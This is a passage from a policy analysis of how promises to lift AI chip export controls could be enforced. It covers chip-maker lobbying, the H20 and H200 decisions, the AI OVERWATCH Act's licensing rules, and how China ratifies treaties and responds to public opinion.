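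The November 2026 rule is likely to be a harder test. Companies in Malaysia, Brazil and the other three countries had eighteen months to plan data centres while BIS was not enforcing a worldwide licence requirement. They now need licences for further advanced chips unless they have American headquarters, and any with large Chinese customers may have to give up that business or separate it from the rest. Morrison Foerster says BIS made "contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements with such customers, so some owners may face questions about data centres they have already built.

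Their total investment is not yet clear, but any that built early were in the position of a state in a sunset bargain, because they had paid before Washington changed the terms.

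## Chip makers as a lobby for lifting restrictions

Data-centre owners in Malaysia and Brazil have no vote in the United States, but the American companies that sell them chips have influence there and lose money when officials refuse a licence. If the government has promised to lift a restriction and those companies want it to end, they may keep pressing for this long after voters have forgotten the promise.

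### How a domestic group can enforce a promise

The political scientist Xinyuan Dai argues in *Why Comply?* (2005) that international agreements can have enforcers inside the country that signed them. Compliance helps some people at home and hurts others, so the people it helps have a reason to watch their government and punish it for cheating. In Dai's game-theoretic model, the government's choice depends on how much electoral leverage these groups have and how well informed they are.

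A group is more likely to act if each member has a lot to gain. Suppose lifting a control would earn one exporter an extra $5 billion a year and create security risks equivalent to a $50 loss for each of 130 million households. The households would lose more in total, $6.5 billion, but none would spend even $50 on a campaign to keep the control. The exporter could sensibly spend tens of millions to end it.

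Exporters also find out about a breach long before outsiders do. A company whose licence applications have gone unanswered for months knows that officials are not releasing chips, whatever they have announced. In November 2026, by contrast, a House committee released figures on chip licences for Chinese companies that covered decisions only up to 11 May.

Lastly, the group needs access to the people who decide. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported in December 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke with government officials several times a day. Few foreign governments have such frequent access to the Commerce Department.

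A chip makers' lobby avoids two weaknesses of audience costs. Its members want the sales, so they do not need to care whether a leader is consistent, and the lobby remains after the leader who made the promise leaves office. But chip makers want to sell chips whether or not anyone has promised to lift the restrictions, so the promise matters only if it makes their lobbying more effective, perhaps by setting a date that companies can plan around and hold officials to.

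People who would lose from compliance can also lobby, a point that the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013) credits to Stephen Chaudoin. Dai (2006), in *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance*, models the competition between supporters and opponents of compliance and concludes that democratic institutions improve compliance only under some conditions. Elections make a government responsive to its constituents, but the most influential constituents may want it to break the agreement.

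### Russia and the Jackson–Vanik amendment

In 1972 the Soviet government began charging educated emigrants a heavy tax, which mainly affected Jews. Congress responded with the Jackson–Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974. The amendment denied normal tariff treatment to communist countries that restricted emigration, unless the president waived the rule or reported that the country complied.

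Russia let people leave after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1994 President Clinton found it in full compliance with the amendment. His successors reported the same. Russian goods therefore faced normal tariffs, but this depended on repeated findings of compliance because the amendment still applied to Russia. In 2001 President George W. Bush promised President Vladimir Putin that he would work with Congress to exempt Russia. Congress did not act, partly because some members wanted to keep the amendment as leverage in other disputes, including one over Russian barriers to American poultry. There is little sign that American voters held the delay against Bush.

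Russia joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 22 August 2012, which put American exporters at a disadvantage. WTO members must give one another normal tariff treatment without conditions. The United States could not do so while the amendment applied to Russia, so WTO rules did not apply between the two countries. Unlike European and Asian companies, American companies could not rely on the commitments Russia had made to join, and Washington could not use the WTO's dispute procedure on their behalf.

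Business groups pressed Congress to repeal the restriction. The House voted for repeal by 365 to 43 in November, and the Senate by 92 to 4 in December. The Senate vote came less than four months after Russia joined and 18 years after Clinton's finding. Russia's entry had lowered *K*, the gain from keeping the restriction, by making the restriction costly for American companies.

Congress combined the repeal that exporters wanted with the Magnitsky Act. The act imposed visa bans and asset freezes on Russians responsible for the death in a Moscow jail of Sergei Magnitsky, a tax adviser who had accused officials of fraud, and on others who had committed serious abuses. These sanctions won over members who had valued the amendment as a statement about human rights. Two weeks after President Obama signed the law, Russia retaliated by banning Americans from adopting Russian children. In April 2022,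 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Congress revoked Russia's normal trade status.

Negotiators of an AI agreement could deliberately copy the useful part of this history. The state waiting for chips could offer American companies something valuable, such as access to its cloud-computing market, that would begin only when the controls ended. Every month of delay would cost those companies money. But Congress could still attach new sanctions to the release, as it did for Russia.

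### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia's sales to China are the closest test of whether chip makers can get AI restrictions lifted. But the US government had not promised China these chips, so the sales don't show whether a lobby can make a government keep a promise to a foreign state.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with performance just below the American export limits of the time. The table shows how the Trump administration treated the H20 and the far more powerful H200.

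| Date | Decision on sales to China | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Government bans the H20 | None |
| July 2025 | Government reverses the ban | In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agree to pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump allows the H200 | Approved customers only, with 25 per cent for the government |
| January 2026 | BIS begins reviewing H200 applications case by case instead of presuming denial | Volume cap, independent testing, customer checks and a 25 per cent tariff |

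The April ban led Nvidia to record a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House days before the reversal in July. Negotiations between the two governments over rare earths may also have contributed to the reversal, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 to those talks. The H200 decision similarly followed a summit between Trump and Xi, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) notes. Khawam explains that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, thought it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. That was close to what Nvidia and AMD wanted, so it is difficult to tell how far the companies persuaded officials and how far officials already agreed with them.

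The January rule limited shipments of each chip to half the number sold in the United States. Khawam puts the resulting ceiling at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. Exporters also had to certify that their Chinese customers had procedures to keep the chips from the Chinese military. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw "significant verification challenges", because a buyer could pass chips on after they reached China.

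Nvidia and AMD got only part of what they asked for. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Nvidia said the review had taken more than half a year and the company had shipped only limited numbers. By mid-November, Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, even under licences it already held.

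### The GAIN AI Act

Chip makers have also lobbied Congress. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, would have required chip makers to offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. Nvidia said in 2025 that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final text after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

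Banks later said that Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists for this fight. CBS News reported a wider industry campaign of nearly $10.5 million to preserve technology sales to China, which Teter helped direct through the Semiconductor Industry Association. Both sums are small beside the sales at stake. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in a recent quarter from selling less advanced chips in China, which is more than $5 million every five hours.

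Keeping a provision out of a bill is much easier than passing a law. Nvidia had to persuade only a few negotiators and had the president's staff on its side, while exporters to Russia needed majorities in both houses. If the controls expired automatically, chip makers would likewise only have to stop Congress from extending them.

The lobby's success also provoked a reaction in Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that within two weeks of Trump's H200 announcement, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee introduced a bill to give Congress oversight of such sales. The Senate added this measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act, to its next defence bill in July 2026. Nvidia and AMD then asked the White House to have the new chip provisions removed or weakened, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia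 and AMD* (Mills, 2026), which cites Politico. This time the lobbying did not keep them out, and by 3 December congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairmen had agreed to include the act and two other chip bills.

Huang, who had resigned and returned as chief executive in November, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee that day, as ABC News noted. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the senators that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. The bill Nvidia had helped to defeat a year earlier had a similar purpose. Banks said that Huang was now "for it", and Huang replied that he did not recall the comment. In the written statement, Huang endorses no bill and says that the government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is to comply.

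A foreign government that had counted on Nvidia to argue for the release of chips would have found this worrying. Nvidia still wanted foreign customers, and Huang told the committee that the world's AI should run on American technology. But the company also needed to repair its relations with Congress. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that profit would "never come before patriotism" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In that atmosphere, a chip maker's support for a promise to China may make the promise less popular.

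Relying on chip makers' technical knowledge can cause difficulties too. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, said that proposed rules for tracking chips were "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who supports the rules, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could track its chips. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. If he is right, legislators should be wary of relying on chip makers to tell them whether a release is safe, since the companies' public advice may depend on what they want to sell.

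### Opponents with money of their own

American technology companies disagree about chip exports. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Khawam points out that commercial interests also divide the industry, because AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips. Anthropic gives national security as its reason, and its commercial interest does not make that reason insincere. Because the industry is split, a government that wanted to keep controls past their end date could cite support from some of the country's most prominent AI companies.

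Large American buyers may also prefer the controls. Manufacturers cannot make enough advanced chips to meet demand, so selling a chip in China may make an American cloud company wait longer for one. Microsoft publicly supported the GAIN AI Act. Shortages also reduce what chip makers gain from lifting restrictions, because Nvidia loses little by giving up a sale in Shanghai if it can sell the same chip in Texas at a similar price. Chip makers would have most reason to press for foreign sales during a slump at home, and negotiators cannot know five years ahead whether the date for lifting restrictions will fall in one.

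These alliances might change if the agreement capped training instead of restricting chips, because AI developers would be restricted themselves. They would probably want the cap lifted, as would the chip makers that supply them. An agreement that lifted training caps and chip controls on the same day would therefore have broader domestic support than one that lifted only chip controls. AI developers could still ask Congress to lift the training cap but keep the chip controls.

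### Customers who stop buying

Nvidia can profit from a release only if customers want the chips. After the H20 reversal, the Chinese government told companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns. When Trump approved the H200, the government told large technology companies to pause their orders. It later gave some of them conditional approval, while reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips as well. The research firm Bernstein forecast that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from about 40 per cent in 2025 to 8 per cent by the end of 2026, and that Huawei's would reach about 50 per cent.

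Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks that Beijing's refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. The tactic works against China if it later needs American exporters to argue its case in Washington. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, and a company that has given up on a market has less reason to lobby for reopening it.

In a sunset bargain, the restriction itself could weaken the lobby for lifting it. During five years without the restricted American chips, foreign customers would find other suppliers and adapt their software to the new chips. Exporters might care most about the market in the first year and least in the fifth, when the promise to lift the restriction falls due. American satellite makers kept lobbying while foreign customers turned elsewhere, but they could still hope to win those customers back. The state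 waiting for the restriction to end could help sustain the lobby by continuing to buy the chips that remained legal, so that American companies kept staff and customers there.

### Selling chips and sharing access

Lifting an export control allows companies to sell but does not oblige them to. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, the 150,000 chips that BIS approved for Tencent would cost $4.5 billion, while 500 chips for a university in a poorer country would cost $15 million. While supplies are short, a chip maker has a strong incentive to serve Tencent first, and it would put little effort into lobbying Washington for the university.

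Many states that might accept limits on AI are closer to the university's position. The exporters' lobby could give them some protection if their restrictions ended on the same day as those on large buyers, because companies lobbying for the large buyers would also be helping them. If each country had its own end date, small markets would have few defenders. Lifting restrictions on time would still not make chips affordable for these states, so a promise of access would have to include reserved supplies or financing, and chip makers might oppose reserving supplies.

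### Release before the agreed date

Chip makers oppose controls during an agreement as much as they oppose controls that outlast it. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, exporters would always stand to gain from exceptions for excluded states. They could also sell more without exceptions by designing chips to fall just below the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20. Companies outside the United States would feel similar pressure. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

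In return for allowing H200 sales, the United States received a share of the revenue and some assurances about customers, but no public commitment from China to limit its AI development. By allowing the sales early, Washington gave up a concession it might have offered later in exchange for such limits.

Suppose the two governments had instead agreed that the United States would lift its chip restrictions after five years of Chinese restraint, and American exporters won an exemption in the second year. China would have the chips with three years of restraint still to go, and the United States would have much less to withhold if China stopped complying.

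## The AI OVERWATCH Act: chip restrictions in statute

Chip makers won the H20 and H200 reversals from a president and officials who could change the rules without Congress. The AI OVERWATCH Act would take away much of that freedom by writing limits on chip exports to China and other rivals into law. Legislators have set a date before which officials may not relax the restrictions, but the text that senators introduced has no end date for them.

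### Two classes of chip

A group of senators led by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced the bill on 30 April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) applies to buyers located or headquartered in a "country of concern", and to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. These countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and the secretary of state can add others from the government's arms-embargo list.

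The bill's broader class, "covered" chips, includes any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. Weaker chips also count if their performance per unit of area is high enough, or if they exchange data with memory at 1,400 gigabytes per second or faster.

"Restricted" chips are the covered chips that the sponsors consider too powerful to sell to these countries at all. A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 21. Any chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 faces a much lower limit, in most cases a TPP of 4,800. Khawam explains that the lower limit is meant to stop companies from designing new chips that fall just short of the limits for older ones.

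| Chip | Approximate TPP | Class | Licence for a Chinese buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | Covered, because of its fast memory | Possible, after notice to Congress |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | Covered | Possible, after notice to Congress |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | Restricted | Never |
| Invented chip launched in 2027 | 5,000 | Restricted | Never |

The hypothetical chip has less than a third of the H200's processing performance, yet BIS would have to refuse it. So nearly all the chips China could still apply for date from 2025 or earlier. As these lose value each year, a ban that at first covers only the best chips would gradually cover almost every chip worth buying.

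### What would happen to licences

BIS would have to deny every application for a restricted chip, and the president could not waive the ban. The bill would cancel existing licences for covered chips on the day it became law, including any unused part of the approvals for H200s and comparable AMD chips. BIS would then have to refuse new applications within one business day until two weeks after the Commerce Department sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for staying ahead of China.

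After that, officials could approve a covered chip only if they had sent the application to two congressional committees at least 30 days earlier, or 60 days in the summer. They would also have to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support a rival's military, intelligence or surveillance work. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that the Defense Department has linked four companies that had received approvals, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, to the Chinese military. It would be hard for officials to honestly certify any of these companies.

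Officials would also have to certify that the sale would not harm America's lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power. A small sale might meet this test, but a sunset bargain would promise China a significant number of chips, and releasing them would almost necessarily narrow the lead. A president who made that promise might therefore be unable to keep it lawfully, even if the chips fell outside the absolute ban.

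The bill does guarantee easier access for American cloud companies that meet security standards. They could send covered chips to their own data centres in most other countries without the usual licence, as long as they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States. BIS would have 90 days to write the standards. Congress is evidently willing to put relief from export controls into statute, though here the relief would go to American companies, not foreign buyers.

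### From bill to defence package

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an earlier version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, then drafted an amendment to the House's annual defence bill with the same thresholds for covered chips (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). In July, Senate leaders put Banks' version into a package of amendments to their own defence bill. By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill and a Senate committee had approved the Senate's, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

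Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. Faisal reported the next day that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed and, citing Bloomberg, that they might release the combined defence bill within days. In early December the act was close to passage but not law.

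Senator Jim Banks presents the bill as support for the president. His *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) says that the bill codifies Trump's own restrictions on the most advanced chips. The White House has been less enthusiastic. When a social media post called the House version an attack on presidential authority, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, replied "Correct". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that no more were necessary.

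Trump may sign anyway. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues that the president wants the military spending and money for the Iran war too much to veto a defence bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that at least a couple of the chip measures had up to a 65 per cent chance of passing.

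Opponents of the Act include Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman who wants a defence bill that does not harm the AI chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Some experts object because the Act would still permit some sales to China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, for example, thinks the United States should sell China no AI chips at all.

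### A minimum period

The ban on restricted chips has no end date in the Senate bill as introduced, although news reports have described the act as a temporary ban. The summary that FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, published the day the bill was introduced gives no end date either. The bill's fixed period applies to the definitions of covered and restricted chips, including the thresholds, which BIS may not change for 24 months after the Commerce Department submits its strategy.

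BIS could then raise the thresholds, but only if the change would not harm national security. The department would have to consult the two committees and update its strategy at least 30 days beforehand. A majority of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, on which the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments sit, would also have to agree. If each department had one vote, any two could block a change. Under the bill, BIS "may" change the thresholds but doesn't have to, so if it never acts, the ban legally continues.

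Suppose the introduced version became law on 20 December 2026 and the department submitted its strategy on 1 March 2027.

| Date | What could happen |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2026 | Existing licences for covered chips end |
| 15 March 2027 | BIS can stop refusing every application for covered chips |
| Mid-April 2027 | Earliest approval, after 30 days' notice |
| 1 March 2029 | BIS gains the power to change the thresholds |
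| No date | The ban on restricted chips ends |

The bill also sets no deadline for the strategy. Officials would have to refuse even the H200 until they finished writing it, and if that took until 2028, the thresholds would stay fixed until 2030. This would be a serious flaw in a sunset bargain, because the government that wanted to delay a release would also decide when the countdown began.

In the version for the defence bill, negotiators cut the ban on chips such as Nvidia's Blackwells, the B200's family, from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item that Senator Jim Banks' office reposted in July. The "two years" appears to be the 24-month freeze on thresholds, so the 18 months is probably a shorter freeze. Faisal's wording in December, "at least 18 months", fits that reading. Banks' own summary is less clear. It says that the bill affirms Trump's ban and "extends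 it for 18 months", which could mean that the statutory ban then expires.

Even if the statutory restriction expired, China would gain no right to the chips. BIS could still refuse licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as it did before. Expiry would return the decision to the executive branch, which reversed itself on the H20 within months.

Shortening the freeze from 24 to 18 months could still change which administration decides. If the freeze still begins when the department submits the strategy, and that happens in March 2027, BIS could act from September 2028, while Trump is president. A 24-month freeze would leave the decision to his successor. Khawam sees this as part of the original design, since the freeze would last for most of Trump's remaining term.

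Khawam also argues that a fixed ban can persist through "legislative inertia" after the reasons for it have weakened, as happened with the satellite controls. He would instead let officials propose sales of the most advanced chips too, and give Congress time to object.

### Thirty days to object

The House version took that procedure from the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Under that law, the government must notify Congress of a major arms sale, usually 30 days before approving it, and Congress can try to stop the sale by passing a resolution of disapproval. The Senate bill as introduced required the notice but included no disapproval procedure, so senators who objected to a sale would have had to get an ordinary law passed in the time available. Faisal reports that the defence-bill version gives Congress 30 days to block a licence.

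Khawam notes that members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval since 1976 and that none has blocked a sale. A large part of the reason is the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had decided not to deport Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya who had overstayed his visa, and the House of Representatives voted on its own to overrule them. The court held that Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president for signature or veto.

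The 1976 act let the two chambers stop an arms sale by majority vote, without the president's approval. After *Chadha*, Congress replaced this with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. A president whose administration proposed the sale will normally veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of each chamber. If 300 of the 435 representatives and 60 of the 100 senators voted against a sale of H200s, the House could override the veto but the Senate would be seven votes short, and the sale would go ahead.

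Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in 1986, when both chambers voted by large majorities against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. But Reagan had by then removed the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the sale to win senators over. The count of 300 failures therefore understates Congress's influence, because it leaves out sales that presidents trimmed or never proposed.

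Much of that influence is informal. The State Department usually shows planned sales to the relevant committees 20 to 40 days before giving formal notice, and it generally waits if a committee's chair or senior opposition member places a "hold". Holds are not binding, and in February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms for Israel despite one. Khawam doubts that a similar custom would develop for chips while the administration opposes the policy behind the bill.

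If the custom did develop, one committee leader could hold up the licences for a promised release for weeks or months without a public vote. The formal procedure also makes refusal easier than approval, because officials must notify Congress before they approve a licence but not when they refuse one. To keep a promise to China, a president would have to defend each sale before two committees, and could avoid doing so by letting the applications fail.

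### A statute that lapses unless Congress renews it

A statute could reverse this by making restrictions end unless Congress acts to keep them. A clause of this kind, invented here, might read:

> The prohibition on licences for restricted chips ends on 1 January 2032. From that date, no official may use this act or any other law to refuse a licence for a chip listed in the annex because of the country where the buyer is based, unless Congress has passed an act during 2031 that names this section and continues the prohibition for no more than one year.

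Officials could still turn down a particular buyer, such as a weapons laboratory. Few legislators would vote for the clause without that exception, though a hostile administration could abuse the exception by finding that every large Chinese company has military links. The one-year limit would make Congress decide each year whether to extend the ban, instead of extending it indefinitely in a single vote.

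| | Minimum period | Lapse unless renewed |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | The ban continues | The ban ends |
| Who must win a vote | Officials who want to relax the ban | Legislators who want to keep it |
| Effect of a presidential veto | Protects a sale from Congress | Protects the end date from Congress |

The veto would help the foreign state in this case. If Congress voted to renew the ban in 2031, a president who wanted to honour the promise could veto the bill, and a third of either chamber could sustain the veto. But legislators could put the renewal into the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The president would then face the pressure that West describes, and might have to break the promise to get the military budget.

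The words "any other law" are meant to stop a president from using emergency powers to continue the ban. Officials could still leave applications unanswered, so the clause would need a deadline after which a licence counts as granted. A later Congress could also repeal the whole section.

The United States has tried something similar on a small scale. In 2003 Congress banned imports from Myanmar under a law that let the ban expire unless Congress renewed it each year. Congress renewed it through 2012, then let it expire in July 2013, after the military had handed power to a nominally civilian government that released political prisoners. Within two weeks President Obama used emergency powers to keep out jade and rubies from Myanmar. Most of the ban ended without a vote, but by then few people in Washington wanted to keep it. An expiry date did not stop Congress from extending the Iran Sanctions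 Act in 2016, when it wanted to keep that law.

A breach would at least be easy to see, because legislators would have to vote on the record by a known date to renew an expiring ban, and exporters with orders waiting would be watching. By contrast, when a minimum period ends and BIS leaves the thresholds alone, there is no vote, announcement or missed deadline to report. But publicity raises the audience cost only if the audience disapproves. Given the 42–2 committee vote for tighter controls, many members of Congress would probably be glad for voters to know they had kept advanced chips from China for another year.

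## China: treaty law, leaders' pledges and public opinion

In a sunset bargain, China might make promises of its own, such as to cap AI training until a set date or to stop restricting rare-earth exports once Washington lifted its chip controls. Chinese leaders could ratify such a promise much more easily than an American president could, and they would face no election if they broke it.

### How China takes on a treaty

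Under the 1982 constitution, China's cabinet, the State Council, negotiates and concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones. The committee has about 170 members, meets roughly every two months while the full congress is not sitting, and needs only a majority to ratify a treaty. The constitution also lets the committee decide to end a treaty, while the American constitution has no provision for ending treaties.

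A 1990 law on treaty procedure requires several kinds of agreement to go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress for ratification, including treaties on peace, borders and extradition, agreements that conflict with Chinese statutes, and any agreement whose parties have said it needs ratification. A foreign government that wanted a Chinese promise ratified could therefore insist on a clause requiring it. But it would learn little from the vote. In Martin's theory, ratification is informative because it takes effort, and in China it takes little because the Communist Party settles its position before the committee meets. The votes are usually close to unanimous.

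China's constitution does not say whether a treaty or a statute prevails when they conflict. A 1986 civil law required courts to follow the treaty, but the Civil Code that replaced it in 2021 has no such clause. Some other statutes, such as the Civil Procedure Law, still have one. A Supreme People's Court interpretation in force since January 2024 sets out how judges should apply treaties in foreign commercial cases, with an exception for China's sovereignty, security and public interest.

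A dispute over an export licence is a case against the government, so different rules apply. In 2002, soon after China joined the World Trade Organization, the Supreme People's Court told judges in such cases to apply Chinese law and, if a provision had more than one reasonable meaning, to choose the one that fitted China's treaties. If China agreed by treaty to stop requiring licences for rare earth exports on 1 January 2032, but the Ministry of Commerce kept requiring them, an exporter could ask a court to read an ambiguous regulation consistently with the treaty. If the regulation plainly required a licence, the treaty would probably not help the exporter.

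China's Export Control Law of 2020 already contains a kind of sunset clause. It allows temporary controls on goods outside the regular control list for up to two years. Before that period ends, officials must review the controls and can then cancel them, extend them or move the goods to the regular list. Foreign buyers therefore know when a review is due, but the law doesn't entitle them to the goods.

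The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 commits China to fulfil its treaties in good faith and to take suitable measures to carry them out, but these must not harm sovereignty, national security or the public interest. Under international law, a state cannot use domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty, so China would still be in breach if it used this provision to keep a restriction. But inside China the provision would give officials a legal reason to keep it, and no independent body could overrule them. The Standing Committee can issue binding interpretations of statutes, and the party supervises the courts. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, told judges to resist the Western idea of judicial independence.

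Party control has one advantage for a foreign government, because a Chinese leader who wants to lift a restriction can be confident that the legislature will go along, whereas Carter's negotiators needed Congress to deliver what they had promised. Putnam's involuntary defection is still possible at the local level. During a clean-air campaign that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent in its own inspectors. If China promised to cap AI training, local officials who wanted the investment might help a company hide a large training run.

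### Audiences without elections

Weeks argues that autocrats can face audience costs because they depend on other powerful people. Officials who want to remove a leader will each act only if enough of the others do, and anyone who moves too early may go to prison. They can coordinate if the leader does not personally control the secret police or decide who holds high office. The Soviet officials who removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 first secured the KGB's support, and nearly all of the top officials kept their posts afterwards. Under Stalin, who could have officials arrested and killed at will, such a plot would have been close to suicidal.

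In Weeks' statistical analysis of military disputes, democracies were no better at signalling resolve than most types of autocracy. The exceptions were mainly "personalist" regimes, where the leader can stop the elite from organising, along with some monarchies and unstable governments.

When Weeks published this in 2008, China had a fairly collective leadership under Hu Jintao. Xi Jinping has since removed the presidency's term limits, taken a third term as party leader and purged many senior officials. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior military officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. China now looks closer to the personalist type, so the people who might punish Xi for breaking a promise are badly placed to do so. Foreign governments also see less of elite politics in Beijing than they once did, so the possibility of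 such punishment gives them little reason to trust his promises.

On the other hand, Xi may still be in office when a promise falls due, whereas an American president who made a five-year promise in 2026 would be gone by January 2029. Staying in office would help bind Xi only if somebody in China would hold him to his word.

In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss treats nationalist protesters as that audience. She argues that the government shows resolve by allowing protests and willingness to compromise by stopping them. Protests are risky for the party because a crowd that starts by denouncing a foreign country may turn on its own government. They also become harder to end the longer they last, so a government that lets them grow makes it harder for itself to back down.

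Weiss compares two crises between China and the United States. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, killing three Chinese journalists, Beijing allowed large demonstrations outside American diplomatic buildings. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in April 2001, Beijing prevented protests, which Weiss reads as a sign that it wanted to protect the relationship. Foreign officials may suspect that the government stages the demonstrations, but Weiss argues that even protests it encourages can get out of hand.

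The part of this argument about stopping protests applies best to a promise. A government that silences nationalists when it signs an agreement accepts some anger at home, which shows that it values the deal. But that anger comes at the signing, so it gives the government no further reason to keep the promise five years later. If nationalists protested again when the promise fell due, they would be more likely to demand that China keep its restrictions than lift them.

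### Experiments on Chinese opinion

Researchers have also run survey experiments in China like the ones Tomz designed for Americans. The most relevant study is *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Costs in an Authoritarian Regime* by Li and Chen (2021), because it covers commitments as well as threats. In experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, Li and Chen found substantial disapproval of a government that failed to follow through on either, especially among people who worried about China's international reputation. They also gathered evidence that citizens find ways to express discontent over foreign policy failures.

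*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes, one using an invented scenario and the other reminding participants of recent events. Participants disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of bluster, or vague tough talk without action. A Chinese leader could conclude that vague commitments are the safest, which would make it harder for a foreign government to get a fixed date for lifting restrictions.

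Official explanations can reduce the public approval a government loses by backing down. Weiss and Dafoe found that approval rose when the government described restraint now as a step towards future success, and when it invoked past injustices by foreign powers. In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Quek and Johnston asked Chinese participants about a crisis in which China threatened force and then backed down. The government lost less approval if it appealed to China's identity as a peaceful nation, cited the economic cost of a war or accepted mediation by the United Nations.

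If the Chinese government wanted to break a promise, it could also write its own explanation, and state media would repeat it with little contradiction. Excuses worked in the American experiments too, but few people in China could safely challenge one in public.

Most of these experiments concern threats. In a territorial dispute, nationalism and a concern for consistency both give people reason to want China to stand firm, so a participant who dislikes seeing it back down may object to the broken word, the retreat or both. If China had promised to resume rare-earth exports to the United States, nationalism would instead be a reason to break the promise. Li and Chen's result on commitments shows that some Chinese citizens care about reliability, but a test of the sunset bargain would need a scenario in which China has to give a rival something valuable to keep its word.

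Chinese participants may also hesitate to criticise their government in a survey, which would make the real penalty larger than the measured one. Disapproval has fewer consequences than in a democracy, since people who think the government has embarrassed China cannot vote for another party.

### Fifty years for Hong Kong

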